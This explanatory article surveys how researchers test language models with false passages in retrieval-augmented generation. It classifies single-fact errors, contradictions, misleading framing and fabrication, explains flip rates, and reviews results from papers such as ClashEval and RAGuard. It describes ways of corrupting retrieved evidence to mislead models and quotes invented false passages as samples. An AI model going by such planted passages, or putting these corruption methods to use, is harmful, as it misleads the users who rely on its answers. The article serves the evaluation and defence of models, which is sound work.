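# Kinds of false evidence used to test language models: plain errors, contradictions, misleading framing and fabrication

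## How language models are tested with false passages

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers questions using two sources. The first is its training, in which it learns to predict text by processing a vast body of writing and retains many facts. Researchers call whatever it can answer from training alone its parametric knowledge, after the parameters (adjustable numbers) that training sets. The second source is the text it is given, which may include documents, search results or a user's own remarks. To test how a model handles bad evidence, researchers add a corrupted passage to that text, one they have written or chosen to lead the model to a wrong answer, and check whether it answers incorrectly.

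Tests with false passages usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which supplements a model's parametric knowledge because that knowledge ends where the training data end. A search component called the retriever compares the question with a store of passages and selects the closest matches, often five, ten or twenty. The model then answers using both the question and these passages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Magic Mushroom*, write this last step as a = G([q; d₁; …; dₖ]), where G is the model, q is the question, d₁ to dₖ are the retrieved documents and a is the answer. The formula includes no check on whether the documents are true. The retriever ranks passages by topic, so a passage with one wrong date can rank as high as the correct one.

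### Baselines and flip rates

Researchers ask a model the same questions under several conditions, because a model that answers wrongly after reading a corrupted passage might have got the question wrong anyway. The no-retrieval baseline is the model's score when it gets no passages and relies on parametric knowledge alone. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls this zero-context prediction. In clean retrieval all the passages are sound, in mixed retrieval some are corrupted, and in fully corrupted retrieval all of them are. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), for example, corrupts none, half or all of the passages.

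Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with no passages, 80 with clean passages and 52 when every passage is corrupted. The 28-point drop from 80 to 52 has two causes. Corrupting every passage removes the good evidence, so even a model that ignored the passages would fall to about 60. The other eight points were lost because the false passages misled the model. Testers need the no-passage score to tell these two losses apart.

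The flip rate tracks individual questions instead of totals. Many papers call it the attack success rate, and it is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when the corruption is added. In the example, suppose 32 of the 80 correct answers become wrong, which is a flip rate of 40%. The total is 52 instead of 48 because the model also correctly answers four of the 20 questions it had missed, by luck or otherwise.

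The flip rate depends on the choice of denominator and baseline. Dividing the 32 flips by all 100 questions gives 32%, and if the no-retrieval answers are the baseline, at most 60 questions can flip. Some papers give only the accuracy without corruption, a, and the accuracy with it, b. The exact flip rate can't be calculated from these, but it must lie between (a − b)/a and (1 − b)/a, or 1 if that is smaller. For accuracies of 80% and 52%, the range is 35% to 60%, which is wide enough to reverse a ranking of two models.

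### One passage, four corruptions

There are four kinds of corrupted passage, and one example can show all of them. The following passage is invented, as are the drug and trial it describes.

> In 2019 a trial compared the heart drug relvadine with a placebo in 1,200 patients. Patients on relvadine went into hospital less often than patients on placebo, but the whole difference came from those under 60. The sponsor stopped the trial early, after 14 months.

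A single-fact error changes one checkable fact and leaves the rest alone. Here "2019" becomes "2014". Some papers call this kind of passage "unambiguous".

A contradiction states the opposite of something in another passage, in the same passage or in the model's own knowledge. The second sentence now reads, "Patients on relvadine went into hospital as often as patients on placebo, at every age."

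Misleading framing uses mostly true statements but selects them, orders them or removes their context so that the reader draws a false conclusion. This version ends the second sentence at the word "placebo" and omits the third. A 70-year-old patient would reasonably conclude that the drug might help, and would have no hint that the evidence came from a shortened trial.

A fabrication adds invented specifics, such as a study, committee, rule or figure that does not exist. Here, the passage's three sentences stay the same and a fourth is added: "In 2021 the Halvorsen Committee on Cardiac Drugs reviewed the data and recommended relvadine for adults of any age." There is no such committee. The added sentence also gives the advice a new provenance, or apparent source.

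| Version | Does it contain a false sentence? | What would one need at hand to notice? | Could a reader refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-fact error: wrong year | Yes, the first | Any reliable record of the trial's date | Yes |
| Contradiction: no benefit at any age | Yes, the second | The original, or another account of the results | Yes, with an account known to be reliable |
| Misleading framing: age limit and early stop removed | No | The missing details themselves | Not sentence by sentence, because each one is true |
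| Fabrication: invented committee | Yes, the fourth | Something like a complete register of such committees | Rarely; most readers could only fail to confirm it |

The misleading version differs from the others because a reader who looks up each sentence will find that it is true. This depends on careful wording. If the original trial had found enough extra admissions among older patients on the drug to cancel the gain among the young, the shortened second sentence would be false and the passage would belong in another category. The false belief comes from inferring "relvadine helps patients like me" from "patients on relvadine did better", and refuting that inference requires the age breakdown.

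The fabricated version does contain a falsehood, but it is hard to disprove because few documents state that a particular committee does not exist. A search that finds no mention of the committee is some evidence that it was made up, and a more thorough search gives stronger evidence.

A common tool for automatic checking is the natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that labels pairs of texts. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) describes the labels as entailment (one text supports the other), contradiction and neutral. Suppose a classifier that makes no mistakes compares the original relvadine passage with each altered sentence. It should label the wrong year and the denied benefit as contradictions. It should label the shortened sentence about hospital admissions as entailment, because it follows from the original, and the sentence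 about the committee as neutral, because the original does not mention one. So even a perfect classifier that has the true passage would flag only two of the four altered sentences.

Media researchers distinguished misleading from fabricated content well before these tests existed. Wardle and Derakhshan (2017), in *Information Disorder*, a report for the Council of Europe, sorted harmful content by falseness and intent. Misinformation is false but shared without intent to harm, disinformation is false and knowingly shared to cause harm, and "mal-information" is genuine information shared to cause harm. The report built on seven types of content that Claire Wardle had set out that February, according to First Draft's *One year on, we’re still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder*. Her later guide, *Understanding Information Disorder* (2019), gives "misleading content" and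 "fabricated content" a chapter each, alongside satire, false connection, false context, imposter content and manipulated content. Tests of language models mostly ignore the writer's intent and measure how the passage affects the answer.

### What a passage can conflict with

The four families overlap because contradiction describes how a text relates to something else, while the other three describe how someone makes a text. The version dated 2014, for example, contradicts every correct account of the trial. If the added sentence stated that the Halvorsen Committee "found the same benefit at every age", it would be both a fabrication and a contradiction. Published schemes also classify contradiction differently. Eletter and colleagues list "conflicting" as one of four families, while Zeng and colleagues use it as the parent heading for misleading, fabricated and unambiguous evidence. Figures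 for "conflicting" passages in two papers may therefore not describe the same kind of material.

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), uses the term context-memory conflict for a clash between the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Whether a conflict exists depends on the model as well as the passage. No model has learned anything about relvadine, so none of the four versions could produce such a conflict. If the drug were real, some models would have learned the trial's date in training, and a wrong year would contradict what they knew. For other models, the year would simply be new information. Xu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose questions for each model that match what it knows.

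A model that follows a passage against its training is not always making a mistake. Xu and colleagues name two causes of context-memory conflict: either the world has changed since training and the passage is right, or the passage is misinformation and the training is right. Pushing a model towards its context helps in the first case and hurts in the second, while pushing it towards memory does the reverse. In their survey, Xu and colleagues found no fixed rule for which source models follow, although models tend to follow coherent and persuasive text over cruder conflicting material. A model could therefore have a low flip rate on corrupted passages because it recognises the errors or because it keeps to its memory whether or not the passage is right. Telling these apart takes a second test in which the passage is correct and the model's memory is out of date.

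Passages can also conflict with one another, which Xu and colleagues call inter-context conflict. Mixed retrieval naturally produces this conflict because it combines sound and corrupted accounts of the same fact. Without further information, a disagreement between two passages shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Fully corrupted retrieval may or may not produce a conflict. If someone alters each copy of the relvadine passage separately, the copies may disagree, giving 2014, 2011 and 2022. If they all give 2014, nothing in the supplied text points to an error. The survey also describes experiments in which models tended to favour the answer that more documents supported and were affected by the order of the documents. A researcher who adds corrupted passages without controlling for number and order is therefore partly measuring the effects of those two factors.

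The third category in the survey, intra-memory conflict, is a model's tendency to give different answers to different wordings of one question because its training left inconsistent traces. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses the same three-way scheme, though its own experiments concern only the first kind. Intra-memory conflict involves no passage, so it is not a form of corrupted evidence, but it can distort the measurement because a model with unstable answers will change some of them even when nobody has corrupted anything. Researchers can estimate how many by asking each clean question twice, in different words.

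That scheme has no separate category for a conflict inside a single passage, but Gokul and colleagues supply one. To build a self-contradictory document, they had a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, pick a sentence from an existing text, write its opposite, build a paragraph around the opposite and add that paragraph to the original. The relvadine passage would become self-contradictory if it kept its second sentence and then reported equal admissions at every age. A reader who attends to the whole text can notice the contradiction without an outside source, but noticing it doesn't settle which half to believe.

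The same researchers also built contradictions that require three documents. In one example, the first document says that a family always takes tropical holidays in winter, the second says that they go skiing every winter, and the third says that they take only one holiday a year, always in winter. The first two statements can both be true on their own, but the third implies that exactly one of them is.

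Two expert human annotators marked 84 of 100 sampled documents with one-document or two-document contradictions as contradictory, but only 17 of 40 with the three-document kind. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign of how subtle the contradictions are, but it may also reflect faulty items. In one of their printed examples, the first and second documents are the same paragraph about an artist, so they cannot be mutually exclusive.

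### Why irrelevant passages test something else

Retrievers often return passages that are useless but not false, and many experiments on "noise" in RAG include them. Zhang and colleagues distinguish several kinds of noise. Their irrelevant documents come from pages about some other question. Their "inconsequential" documents come from the right page. These are accurate but lack the answer, and the researchers used GPT-4 to check both points. They made the "distracting" documents by replacing the entities on which the answer depends, so these are corrupted passages in the sense used here. A fourth group, "low quality", mixes false statements with badly formatted or nearly empty text.

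A model has to ignore an irrelevant passage and find the answer elsewhere. A corrupted passage is on topic and contains a wrong answer that the model has to reject. A model that can do the first may not be able to do the second, so a score that combines them is hard to interpret.

In *Magic Mushroom*, Zhang and colleagues gave each model ten documents per question and raised the share of noisy ones, drawn from all four groups, from none to all. On single-step questions, the correctness score of Qwen2.5-72B, an open Chinese model, fell from 84.3 with no noisy documents to 79.8 with five, 52.2 with nine and 14.2 with ten. The steepest drop came when they removed the last sound document, which left the model without the answer in front of it. The overall scores don't show how much of the fall was due to false statements.

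Some of it was refusal rather than error, as the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 9.3% to 45.3% over the same range. Declining is sensible when ten documents contain nothing usable, and much better than repeating a planted falsehood. A flip rate that counts every response except the correct answer as wrong treats the two alike, unless the researchers report refusals separately, as Zhang and colleagues did.

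## Swapped facts compared with fully written false passages

Models accept some false passages far more often than others, partly because of how researchers make them. The method that takes the least work is to swap one name or number in a true passage, which usually produces a single-fact error. Another method, which takes more work, is to have a language model write a new passage supporting the wrong answer. Early experiments with swaps suggested that models often ignore the passage and rely on what they learned in training. A 2023 experiment with fully written passages suggested that models often follow the passage instead.

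### Swapping one name

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated the swap, which researchers call entity substitution, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their program takes a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer, and keeps only questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. It then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the dataset. In one example, the question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the model still answered "Germany" after the passage was altered to say that the country declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917.

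Human graders judged 84% of the swapped passages grammatical, compared with 98% of the originals. But a grammatical passage can still contain details that don't fit the swapped fact. The sentence about Taiwan is grammatical, for example, even though the date and the war still point to Germany.

The main model was T5, an early Google language model that the researchers trained further on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with one retrieved passage per question. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. After the swap, it gave the original answer at most 20% of the time and rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. Its remaining answers matched neither, and in a sample of 40 of these, nearly half did not appear in the passage. A version trained on questions about news stories kept the original answer up to 75% of the time.

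Longpre and colleagues summarised this with a memorisation ratio, which divides the number of original answers by the combined number of original and substitute answers. The ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training and 1.5% on those whose answers had not. It leaves out answers that are neither the original nor the substitute, so it can't stand in for a flip rate. A model that keeps 20% of its correct answers has a flip rate of 80%, whatever it answers instead. The researchers also had the opposite aim from people who test misinformation. They wanted models to follow up-to-date documents, so they scored the substitute as correct.

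On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Training mattered as much as size. Models trained with poorly matched passages ignored the passage more often, and adding swapped passages to the training data cut the 27.1% to 1.9%. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, supplied many passages at once, and some of the effect, between 2% and 15%, remained even after they swapped the answer in every passage.

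These were small models trained for a single task, and their scores are now out of date, but researchers still use the swap. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt that changes "Paris" to "Athens" in the sentence "Paris is the capital city of France". *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset of swapped passages, lists its known faults, including pronouns that still match the old name and foreign cities described as being in Illinois.

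### Writing a passage for the opposite answer

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that such leftovers revealed the swaps. They tested eight models, including the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, on two sets of questions. PopQA has about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and StrategyQA has true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning.

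The researchers first had each model answer the questions without any passages and write a paragraph of background to support each answer. They dropped any question that the model declined to answer. They then chose an opposing answer, either another entity of the same kind or the reverse verdict, and had ChatGPT write a short passage supporting it. The prompt allowed made-up content as long as it was "as realistic as possible".

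The researchers then used an NLI model to check that each passage supported its own answer, and it was right in 99% of the 200 cases they inspected by hand. They also showed each model its own paragraph and repeated the question. If the answer changed, they took the first answer to be unstable and discarded the question. This removed 2.3% of PopQA questions for Llama2-70B and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B, both open models. About 7,900 PopQA questions passed all the checks for ChatGPT, and about 9,500 did for GPT-4.

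One of the written passages names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, places the royal palace there, and cites an official government website. Another credits a Vivaldi opera to a composer of video-game music and adds an interview and a premiere in Milan. Passages like these are fabrications as well as contradictions.

For comparison, Xie and colleagues swapped facts in paragraphs the models had written. One altered passage names London instead of Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but still mentions the Washington Monument. Given this passage, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The models tended to keep their memorized answers when given such passages, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Larger versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna did so more than smaller ones.

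The fully written passages had the opposite effect. When the models saw two of them and nothing else, ChatGPT kept its remembered answer on 3.7% of PopQA questions and GPT-4 on 8.9%. PaLM 2 kept its answer most often of the eight models, at 15.8%. The researchers read 50 of the cases in which a model kept its answer and attributed 34 to a flaw in the question or the passage, such as a passage arguing that snow is black.

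These figures measure how readily models follow a single written account, true or false. They don't give a flip rate or show how often false passages misled the models, because some of the passages were true. Without passages, ChatGPT had answered only 44.6% of the PopQA questions correctly and GPT-4 only 50.8%, and Xie and colleagues kept the wrong answers in the experiment. Where a remembered answer was wrong, they took the opposing answer from the dataset, so the passage supported the correct answer.

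### When the model sees both sides

Xie and colleagues then mixed passages supporting the remembered answer with passages supporting the opposing one. The table shows how often three of the models kept the remembered answer on PopQA, as a percentage of the times they chose either answer.

| Passages backing the remembered answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
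| 1 of 3 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.9 |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.0 |

The researchers describe this as confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that agrees with what one already believes. GPT-4's results fit that description, since it kept its answer half the time even when two passages opposed it and only one supported it. ChatGPT's results fit less well, because with one passage on each side it chose the opposing answer more often than its own. It kept its own answer 20 points more often with two passages on each side, but the researchers used some human-written Wikipedia text in the larger sets, so the kind of evidence may have changed along with the amount.

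For some models, the order of the passages mattered more than their content. Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the opposing passage came first, so it mostly followed whichever passage came last. PaLM 2 also tended to favour the last passage. ChatGPT slightly favoured the first, and GPT-4 hardly changed with the order.

### Changing a value by degrees

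In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how much it matters whether a false value is slightly wrong or absurd. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news figures, years, names and places, each with a real document that contained the answer, and then altered the answer by set amounts. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They altered names to three degrees, changing Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. A later test, RAGStress, also grades its errors by severity.

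One question is about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The figure in the document is 30 mg. Without the document, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 20 mg.

| Change to the document | Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.1 | 3 mg | 20 mg |
| × 0.4 | 12 mg | 20 mg |
| None | 30 mg | 30 mg |
| × 1.5 | 45 mg | 45 mg |
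| × 10 | 300 mg | 20 mg |

The accurate document corrected the model, and the documents with extreme values had no effect. Only the moderate error did harm, moving GPT-4o from a dose below the limit to one 50% above it. However, distance from the model's own answer doesn't explain every row. GPT-4o had answered 20 mg, and it rejected 12 mg, which is fairly close, but accepted 45 mg, which is more than double.

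Over the whole dataset, models accepted the altered value less often the further it was from the correct one. The next table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without a document, so GPT-4o's results exclude the olanzapine question. The last column is the flip rate as a percentage, which is the sum of the two columns before it.

| Model | Gave the document's false answer | Gave some other answer | Flip rate |
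|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 10.2 | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 16.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 12.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 6.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.2 |

Llama-3 adopted fewer false answers than GPT-4o but lost more of its correct ones, because it often gave an answer that was in neither the document nor its earlier response. Ranking the two models by acceptance would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by flip rate.

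Wu and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong. Claude Opus took the document's answer 90.1% of the time and GPT-4o 90.3%. So Claude Opus was better than GPT-4o at telling correct documents from incorrect ones, and its low flip rate didn't come from ignoring documents in general.

Confidence had a smaller effect. Wu and colleagues measured it as the probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer when it had no document. The more confident the model, the less often it accepted the document's version. When confidence rose by 10 percentage points, acceptance fell by at most 4.5 points, and by only 1 point for some kinds of question. Confidence still helped in choosing between answers. The researchers ranked each answer's confidence against others of its kind, and kept the no-document answer whenever it ranked above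 the answer given with the document. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, though the model also ignored correct documents more often.

Acceptance rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. GPT-4 accepted fewer altered values when it was invited to use its own judgement than when it was told to adhere strictly to the document.

Some of the distances are unreliable. One printed example gives the Olympic record for 10,000-metre speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of about 200 metres a second. The most extreme "error" in that series, a little over eight minutes, is much closer to a time a skater could achieve, and GPT-4o accepted it.

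### Newer models and more careful passages

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, ran a related test on five open models and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. They took questions on which real sources disagree and worked out which answer each model favoured. For a plausible contradiction, they used a real passage supporting the other answer. For an implausible one, they had GPT-4o rewrite a passage until it made little sense. For a question about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible rival explanation is Mars's gravity and an implausible one is a dance party.

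In one task the researchers told the model to answer from memory and ignore the passage. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its earlier view, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The old pattern persists in a much stronger model, and a drop of 55 points is large given the instruction to ignore the passage. A "wrong" answer here means that GPT-5.2 departed from its earlier view despite that instruction. The answer may not have been false, because both answers had support in real sources.

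In another task, models received a passage for each side and had to report the disagreement. All six scored 2 to 13 points lower when the contradicting passage was plausible. Earlier results from ConflictBank, a 2024 dataset, were similar. According to the summary in *MillStone* (2025), reasonable-seeming conflicts close to what a model already knew caused more confusion than explicit factual errors.

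The most recent of these datasets goes further to make its false passages persuasive. For *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write statements contradicting the findings of scientific papers. They asked for plausible rebuttals in the style of the original, with altered findings, different methodological outcomes or a shift to other variables, and ruled out simply inserting "not". In one example, the true statement is that the drug metformin speeds the healing of scarred lungs in mice. In two invented statements, the drug's mechanism did not help diseased cells or even kept the scarring going.

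Seven models answered 1,004 questions while shown misinformation of this and related kinds. GPT-5 got 61.5% right, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6%, which are low scores for models at or near the front of the field in 2025. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, got 27.5%. Yang and colleagues argue that swapped names produce only shallow contradictions, but they included no swapped or negated versions of the same statements, so their results can't show that rebuttals mislead models more than swaps do. The scores are also accuracies, not flip rates.

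They also found that the seven models relied most on the first passage when summarising conflicting ones, whereas in 2023 Llama2-7B and PaLM 2 had favoured the last.

### Is it incoherence that gives swaps away?

Xie and colleagues attribute the failure of swaps to incoherence, but their written passages also differ from the swapped ones in other ways. The passage about Néma has 87 words and states four times that the town is the capital. ChatGPT's own paragraph about Paris, which a swap would alter, has 56 words and states once that Paris is the capital. If "Néma" replaces "Paris" in that paragraph, the result reads quite smoothly, describing a capital chosen for its central location, with a long history as a royal centre. So a swap isn't always incoherent, and a written passage usually contains more text and more argument.

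In an experiment in the appendix of the same paper, ChatGPT chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time when each side had one full passage. When the researchers cut the opposing passage down to its bare answer, the figure fell to 18.8%. Incoherence can't explain that fall, because a bare answer has no other text to contradict. Cutting the passage that supported ChatGPT's remembered answer made almost no difference. A claim seems to need supporting text only when it goes against the model's training.

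Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found something similar in newer models. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 one-line premises that contradicted common knowledge, such as heavy rain making deserts expand, and asked a yes-or-no question about what would follow. Accuracy fell to near the 50% expected from guessing. Because the task requires reasoning from a supposition, it is only indirect evidence about false passages.

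The bare-answer experiment removes length and argument together, but Sun and colleagues tested them separately. They took plausible contradicting passages and either added an explanation of why the model's own answer was wrong or repeated the passage until it was about as long as the explained version. When the models had to answer from the passage alone, repetition helped at least as much as the explanation did. When they had to answer from memory, the explanation drew them away from their own answers much more than repetition did, so extra length alone doesn't account for the effect.

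Comparisons at a fixed length suggest that coherence matters. *ClashEval* changes one value in a document and leaves the amount of text and argument nearly the same, yet models accept the value less often as it becomes more absurd. Longpre and colleagues had earlier seen a similar effect when they deliberately made nonsensical swaps. When a name replaced a date or number in a familiar question, T5's memorisation ratio was at least 83%, compared with less than 30% for ordinary swaps across all types of answer.

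*ClashEval* also shows that a swapped fact can mislead a model. GPT-4o accepted 60.8% of the altered values, although each was a single change inside a real document. One likely reason is that the surrounding text gives few clues that a dose is wrong, whereas a mention of the Washington Monument makes a swap to London obvious. The questions were also more obscure, and GPT-4o had rewritten the altered excerpts about drugs and news to read naturally.

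On this evidence, models reject swapped passages partly because the passages are incoherent and partly because they lack argument. Xie and colleagues changed both at once, so their result can't show how much each contributes. A low flip rate on swapped names is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a well-written false article. Separating the two causes would take four equally long versions of each false claim, coherent and incoherent, with and without supporting argument. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) applies a similar control to single statements, expressing each claim in 19 ways while keeping its content the same.

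## Real posts that mislead language models: RAGuard

Researchers wrote or altered most of the false passages in those experiments, either themselves or with language models. People online also mislead by leaving things out, quoting old figures or stating opinions with great confidence. RAGuard, the dataset that Zeng and colleagues introduced in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, therefore uses people's posts from the discussion site Reddit. The test gives a model a claim by an American politician along with some posts, and the model has to classify the claim as true or false. In the version of the paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Zeng and colleagues report that every system they tested did worse with the posts than without them.

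### A tree of document types

Zeng and colleagues found that earlier papers used inconsistent names for bad evidence, so they arranged the names in a tree. The tree separates documents that support the correct verdict from "noisy" documents, which make it harder to reach. Noisy documents are either conflicting or non-conflicting, and each class is divided into types.

| Type | Parent class | Definition | In RAGuard? |
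|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | None | Helps a model reach the correct verdict, by stating the answer or by giving context | Yes |
| Misleading | Conflicting | Distorts facts through selective framing, omission or bias, and may be partly true | Yes |
| Fabricated | Conflicting | Deliberately constructed to contain factual errors | No |
| Unambiguous | Conflicting | Conflicts naturally with the answer to a question that is itself unambiguous | No |
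| Irrelevant | Non-conflicting | Related to the claim but too unspecific to settle it | Yes |
| Random | Non-conflicting | Unrelated to the claim | No |

In RAGuard, "supporting" refers to the verdict and not to the claim, so a document that refutes a false claim is supporting evidence. FEVEROUS, an older fact-checking dataset, labels some documents "refute", but the RAGuard researchers point out that these documents are good evidence because they correctly show that a claim is false.

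"Fabricated" covers any text that someone has altered to include an error, from the swapped names and doses in the previous section to invented studies and committees. "Unambiguous" describes the question, not the passage, and the definition allows a passage to contain more than one wrong fact. The term comes from QACC, a dataset of about 1,500 questions for which human annotators marked conflicting search results. These differences matter for later work, including MIRAGE, by Eletter and colleagues, which reuses the categories.

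Misleading evidence fits awkwardly as a type of conflicting evidence. Zeng and colleagues define conflicting evidence as evidence that contradicts the correct answer or "some aspect of the prediction". They also argue that a misleading document steers a reader towards the wrong verdict without directly opposing the right one, often by mixing in partial truths. The two definitions are compatible only if "some aspect" is read broadly. A post that omits an age limit, as the shortened relvadine passage does, contradicts nothing, but it would still belong under conflicting evidence because of the verdict it encourages.

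### How a post gets its label

The claims come from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation that rates statements by politicians. According to the research group's dataset card on the data-sharing site Hugging Face (account UCSC-IRKM), the speakers were US presidential candidates between 2000 and 2024. PolitiFact uses a scale with several steps between true and false, but RAGuard has only two verdicts. Of its 2,648 claims, 1,333 are true and 1,315 are false, so always giving the same answer would score about 50%.

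To find evidence, Zeng and colleagues used Google to search Reddit for posts related to each claim. They collected 16,331 posts, about six per claim, with an average length of 161 words. Many begin with a question word such as "Why" or "How", and others with "CMV", Reddit shorthand for "change my view". The posts are quite unlike the encyclopedia text used in most earlier tests, and many aren't meant to report a fact.

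GPT-4 then labelled the posts in what the researchers call a simulated fact-checking exam. Given one claim and one post at a time, it answered whether it agreed with the claim "based on the DOCUMENT". A post was "supporting" if GPT-4's answer matched PolitiFact's verdict, "misleading" if the answer was the opposite, and "irrelevant" if the post didn't contain enough information to decide.

| Label | Posts | Share of posts | Claims with at least one |
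|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2,685 | 16.4% | 955 |
| Misleading | 1,812 | 11.1% | 788 |
| Irrelevant | 11,834 | 72.5% | Not given |

The label depends on the verdict GPT-4 reaches from a post, regardless of whether the post is true. An accurate post about the wrong year counts as misleading if it leads GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, and a post that rejects a false claim for an equally false reason counts as supporting. This method can label thousands of posts, more than hand annotation had allowed, but nobody checks how the posts labeled misleading actually mislead.

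### Accuracy with and without the posts

The researchers tested eight models with no posts and with two kinds of retrieval. In ordinary retrieval, a retriever searched the whole collection and supplied the posts closest to the claim, whatever their labels. In the other kind, which the paper calls oracle retrieval, the model received the posts already linked to the claim. One version of the oracle test used only the misleading posts.

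Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 74.5% with no posts and 36.0% with misleading posts only. This drop of 38.5 percentage points left it well below the 50% expected from guessing. If both scores cover the same claims, its flip rate was between 52% and 86%. Zeng and colleagues report an average drop of 46.5% across models, but that figure matches the average for only seven of the eight. The average for all eight is about 43.5%, so the remaining model must have lost much less than the others.

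Ordinary retrieval did less damage than the linked posts, but it still left every model below its no-retrieval baseline. This result is arguably more informative, because nobody picked the retrieved posts for their effect on GPT-4, and a system that searches the open web could easily return similar ones.

Retrieval can help political fact-checking. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a system that retrieves summaries matched to the claims. Models working from memory had macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 (macro F1 averages a model's performance over the possible verdicts, and 1 is perfect). With nine summaries, GPT-4o reached 0.90, and even the small Llama-3.2-3B gained 0.26. The retriever found the matching summary among its first three results 96% of the time, so the models usually received text very close to the answer.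 The scores aren't comparable with RAGuard's accuracies, but the contrast suggests that the trouble in RAGuard comes from the documents available to the retriever.

The models failed in RAGuard even though the test prompt warned them that the posts could be misleading. The researchers also tried corrective RAG (CRAG), a standard remedy in which an extra component grades each retrieved passage and discards or replaces the poor ones, but it did not protect the models from misleading posts. This is probably because CRAG grades passages by relevance, and a post about the exact claim in question is highly relevant even when its argument is bad.

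People did better than models on the same kind of material, according to the paper, but the comparison is small. Four members of the research team worked on 64 items. With so few items, chance alone can move a score by 10 points or more in either direction. The team members also knew what the dataset was for, and were probably more suspicious of the posts than ordinary readers would be. The study makes it plausible that a careful person can see through many of these posts, but it doesn't reliably measure the gap between people and models.

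### Opinions and figures from another period

The paper discusses two ways in which posts misled models. In one example, a model mistook an opinion for a fact. This could happen with one of RAGuard's false claims, "America is one of the highest-taxed nations in the world". Suppose a poster complains of being taxed to death and adds that no other country would put up with it. The post doesn't compare tax rates between countries, so it is evidence of little but the poster's mood. A model that treats it as evidence about tax rates will call the claim true.

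Such a post may not be very subtle. Zeng and colleagues define misleading evidence by its subtlety, yet conclude from their examples that models are especially vulnerable to "overtly misleading information". If so, RAGuard partly measures how often models fail to recognize what kind of text a post is, an easier task than spotting a missing detail.

The other example is a post that gives a correct number for one year, which a model can then use to judge a claim about a different year. This could happen with two claims that the dataset marks as true, one that 22 veterans take their own lives each day and another that the number is 20. An accurate post giving either figure would seem to contradict the other claim, unless the reader checks the dates.

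Some of RAGuard's claims may be impossible to check, because the published claims file lists each claim, its verdict and the linked posts, but not the date or the speaker. One claim reads "70 percent of Florida is in drought today", and a reader can't tell which day "today" was. When a model gets a claim like that wrong, the missing date may be as much the cause as the post.

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested the same failure with questions that state their scope. Each of the 959 multiple-choice questions specifies a year, place or subject. One, for example, is about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. One passage gives the true figure for January 1, 2016, and a matching false passage assigns that figure to 2015, so both favour the same wrong option. The researchers also had a passage with the correct answer, and they let models answer "insufficient information".

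The test used six open models of modest size, all well behind today's best. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong option that the passages favoured, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly with no passage.

| Passages shown | True passage, wrong year, place or subject | False passage, right year, place and subject |
|---|---|---|
| That passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
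| With the correct passage, average of both orders | 0.9% | 21.0% |

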